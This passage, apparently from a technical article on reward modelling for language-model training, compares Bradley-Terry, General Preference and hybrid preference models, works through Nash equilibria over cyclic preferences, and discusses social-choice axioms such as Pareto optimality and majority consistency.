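The best hybrid model beat the best alternative by 1.23 percentage points with Gemma and 0.85 with Llama. These leads are small, since the choice of questions alone gives each average a standard error of about 1.3 points, although comparing models on the same questions is somewhat more precise. The researchers emphasize the results on questions with several equally good answers, but scores there change in steps of 1/102, and the lead over Bradley-Terry with Llama is one step, or a single question.

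These gains are hard to attribute to cycles. The benchmark has correct and incorrect answers, so its answer key contains no cycles. Other details of the network mattered about as much. Replacing the prompt-dependent weight on the vectors with a fixed one lowered the best Gemma model's score by 1.14 points, nearly its whole lead. Removing the limit on vector length from the larger Llama model raised its accuracy to 71.25%, above every result in the table.

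The General Preference Model's advantage over Bradley-Terry also depends on the baseline. On the original RewardBench with Gemma-2B-it, Zhang and colleagues reported 74.85% for Bradley-Terry and 82.29% for the General Preference Model, a gap of 7.44 points. When both were retrained for the hybrid model paper, Bradley-Terry reached 79.76% and the General Preference Model 80.99%, a gap of only 1.23 points.

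The downstream tests used the preference models to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In each of three rounds, the Llama model generated five responses per prompt, and training made those with high average win rates more probable. The table shows results after the third round: length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, and win rates against an older GPT-4 on Arena-Hard. Each column names the network underlying the preference model.

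| Preference model | AlpacaEval, Gemma | AlpacaEval, Llama | Arena-Hard, Gemma | Arena-Hard, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.1% | 33.1% | 29.9% | 29.9% |
| Bradley-Terry | 40.1% | 40.6% | 40.9% | 43.7% |
| General Preference Model | 40.3% | 41.1% | 42.1% | 41.2% |
| Hybrid | 43.0% | 40.6% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| Hybrid, changing weights | 44.8% | 41.9% | 46.8% | 44.7% |

The hybrid model clearly improved results when built on the small Gemma network. With the stronger Llama network, it was level with Bradley-Terry on AlpacaEval and less than a point ahead on Arena-Hard.

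The last row changes the weights on the two parts from round to round. The score has a weight of 2 and the cyclic part a weight of 0 in the first round, and by the third round the weights are 1.58 and 0.42. So the best results came from training that gave the cyclic part less than its normal weight throughout. Reversing the schedule, so that the cyclic part dominated, gave 38.7% on AlpacaEval with the Llama network, below the 40.6% for constant weights. That is well above the 33.1% before training, which suggests that the "cyclic" part contains a lot of ranking information.

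Response length is another complication. In Zhang and colleagues' own downstream tests, the General Preference Model had higher raw win rates than Bradley-Terry in all 12 comparisons, but lower length-controlled win rates in 10 of them. Its responses were also longer, averaging 3,249 tokens in the most extreme case, compared with 1,969 under Bradley-Terry.

### What should the language model optimise?

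If no single score represents the preferences, maximising reward is no longer a clear objective. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces it with a game between two policies, which are probability distributions over responses. Each policy produces a response, and the policy whose response people prefer wins. Training looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. The game is symmetric, so an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent.

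For a cycle of three responses, the equilibrium has a simple formula. Each response's probability is proportional to the majority's excess over 50% in the contest between the other two. Taking the observed shares at face value, A beats B with 55%, B beats C with 75% and C beats A with 60%. A's weight is therefore the 25 points between B and C, B's is the 10 points between C and A, and C's is the 5 points between A and B. The policy writes A 62.5% of the time, B 25% and C 12.5%. As a check, A's chance of winning against this mixture is

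0.625 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.55 + 0.125 × 0.40 = 0.50,

and the same calculation gives 0.50 for B and C. D would win only 13% of the time, so the policy never writes it.

Unlike Bradley-Terry, the equilibrium favours A over B. A's 19–1 record against D does not affect this, because D is not in the mixture. This makes the equilibrium less sensitive to which weak responses are in the data. If someone added an exact copy of D and collected the same results against it, A would overtake B under Bradley-Terry, with 57 wins to 56, but the equilibrium would not change. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that near-copies are especially common among responses generated by a language model.

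But the equilibrium is very sensitive to close contests. If B had beaten A 11 to 9 instead of losing 11 to 9, B would have a majority against every other response, and the policy would output B every time. Changing two of the 120 labels raises B's share from 25% to 100%. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is a single response if and only if that response beats every other by majority, even if the others form a cycle.

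*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which smooths these jumps. If the four responses start out equally likely and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the equilibrium is 38% A, 44% B, 17% C and 1% D. Changing the same two labels raises B to 60% instead of 100%. The penalty also puts B ahead of A with the original labels, because it keeps weaker responses in the mixture and B does better than A against C. The paper proves that its training algorithm approaches the penalised equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

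### What randomising means in practice

Language models already generate text by random sampling, so a mixed policy needs no extra mechanism. Each user gets one response, not a blend of A, B and C, but someone who asks the same question twice may get different answers. That could suit a request for a poem, but for a factual question we would expect one answer to win a majority against each of the others.

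The benefit of randomising can be small. In the example, the mixture wins at least 50% of the time against any opponent. A model that always wrote B would win at least 45%, since its worst opponent is A. Always writing A would guarantee only 40%.

Liu and colleagues present mixed policies as a way to preserve minority preferences without an explicit penalty. This works only when preferences form a cycle. In the earlier example of a chatbot for college applicants, 60% of users prefer essay tips alone to either response that mentions grants, so the unpenalised equilibrium would never mention grants. Bradley-Terry serves the minority better here because it ranked the compromise response first.

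A developer can also apply the idea without further training. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) draws N responses from a language model, compares them in pairs, computes an equilibrium over those N and samples the answer from it. This takes on the order of N² preference queries (120 distinct pairs for 16 responses), whereas best-of-N sampling with a reward model takes N scores. A General Preference Model would reduce the computation, because 16 vectors determine the log-odds of all 120 pairs.

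### When the reward contradicts a unanimous preference

Voting theory also reveals problems other than cycles. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) considers two basic requirements for reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if every judge prefers one response to another, it gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences form a complete order that the reward model can represent, the rewards follow that order. The paper proves that fitting a linear reward (a weighted sum of fixed features) with the Bradley-Terry loss can violate both requirements, even when every pair is compared equally often.

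A reward model can give accuracy no weight even when most judges value it and none object to it. Suppose three responses have lengths of 300, 200 and 100 words and accuracy scores of 1, 1 and 0. Two thirds of the judges value an extra hundred words as much as a point of accuracy, so they rank the responses from longest to shortest. The other third only want brevity and have the opposite order. Each longer response therefore wins two thirds of its comparisons with a shorter one. The best-fitting scores are equally spaced, 0.47 apart. Length alone fits these scores exactly, so the weight on accuracy is zero.

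Suppose each response has a near-copy, close enough that the weights hardly change. The copy of the shortest response has 99 words and an accuracy of 0.02. Every judge prefers it to the original, the first group because it is more accurate and the second because it is shorter. But the reward model scores it lower than the original because it is shorter.

The shared features cause this, not Bradley-Terry itself. Suppose each response can have any score, every pair is compared equally often and each judge has a consistent ranking. If all the judges prefer i to j, then i beats every third response at least as often as j does, and also beats j, so i has more wins and a higher score. But majority consistency can fail even with unrestricted scores, as it does in the chatbot example.

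A more flexible reward can still go against unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of any fixed width of at least two with suitably bounded weights. They also show that better data can help linear rewards. If comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the compared responses are always equally far apart, linear rewards respect unanimity under some further assumptions, though majority consistency can still fail.

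With thousands of annotators, unanimous preferences are rare. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore treat a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the judges. A reward model that violates unanimity can then give a response a lower reward than another even though it is both more helpful and less harmful. That would be a serious fault, though the proofs show only that it can happen, not how often.

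Ge and colleagues propose a rule that meets both requirements. It builds the ranking from the top down, favoring responses that beat many others by majority vote. At each step, it checks that some linear reward could produce the ranking so far without contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule assumes that a linear reward can represent every judge's ranking.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, October 2026) drops that assumption. Its algorithm gives each response its own small adjustment, called slack, on top of its linear reward. A linear program finds the smallest total slack that satisfies all the unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as possible. If the majorities form a cycle, the algorithm first removes enough majority preferences to break it, but never a unanimous one.

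New responses have no slack, so only the linear part is useful for scoring them. A second program therefore adds a penalty for each comparison the linear part gets wrong. On a dataset of human deliberation, the resulting linear reward had 16.12% fewer violations than linear Bradley-Terry. The method still left most of the violations in place, even though it had the advantage of directly minimising a penalty on them. The comparison does not test whether fewer violations would produce a better language model.

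### The case for a single score

We cannot tell from most preference data whether a reward model needs a vector instead of a single score for each response, because the data consists of separate pairs, which form no loops. Any cycle that a model predicts then comes from how the network generalises across prompts, and a more flexible model can generalise wrongly in more ways.

A single score also makes training simpler. The developer can rank any number of responses, inspect the highest-scoring ones for errors and use the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. In a preference game, a response's value depends on the opponent's current responses, so it changes during training. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) gives training methods with proven convergence rates that improve as preferences come closer to score differences. The tests of the hybrid model also showed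 some instability. After three rounds, language models trained with the General Preference Model scored 7.70 and 7.55 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, down from 8.07 before training, while those trained with Bradley-Terry scored 8.08 and 7.99.

If cycles are mostly noise, removing them should help more than modelling them. *Voting with the Graph* tests this with AI judges, whose verdicts on four responses were circular in 5% to 9% of cases. The method searches for an order that agrees with most of the verdicts, discards the verdicts that contradict it, and uses each response's remaining wins minus losses as its reward. A language model trained this way won 52.9% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, compared with 52.5% when the reward was HodgeRank's score and 51.6% when it was the plain win rate. Results varied by about one percentage point between training runs, so with five runs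 per method, these differences are only modest evidence for removing cycles and don't show which of the top two methods is better.
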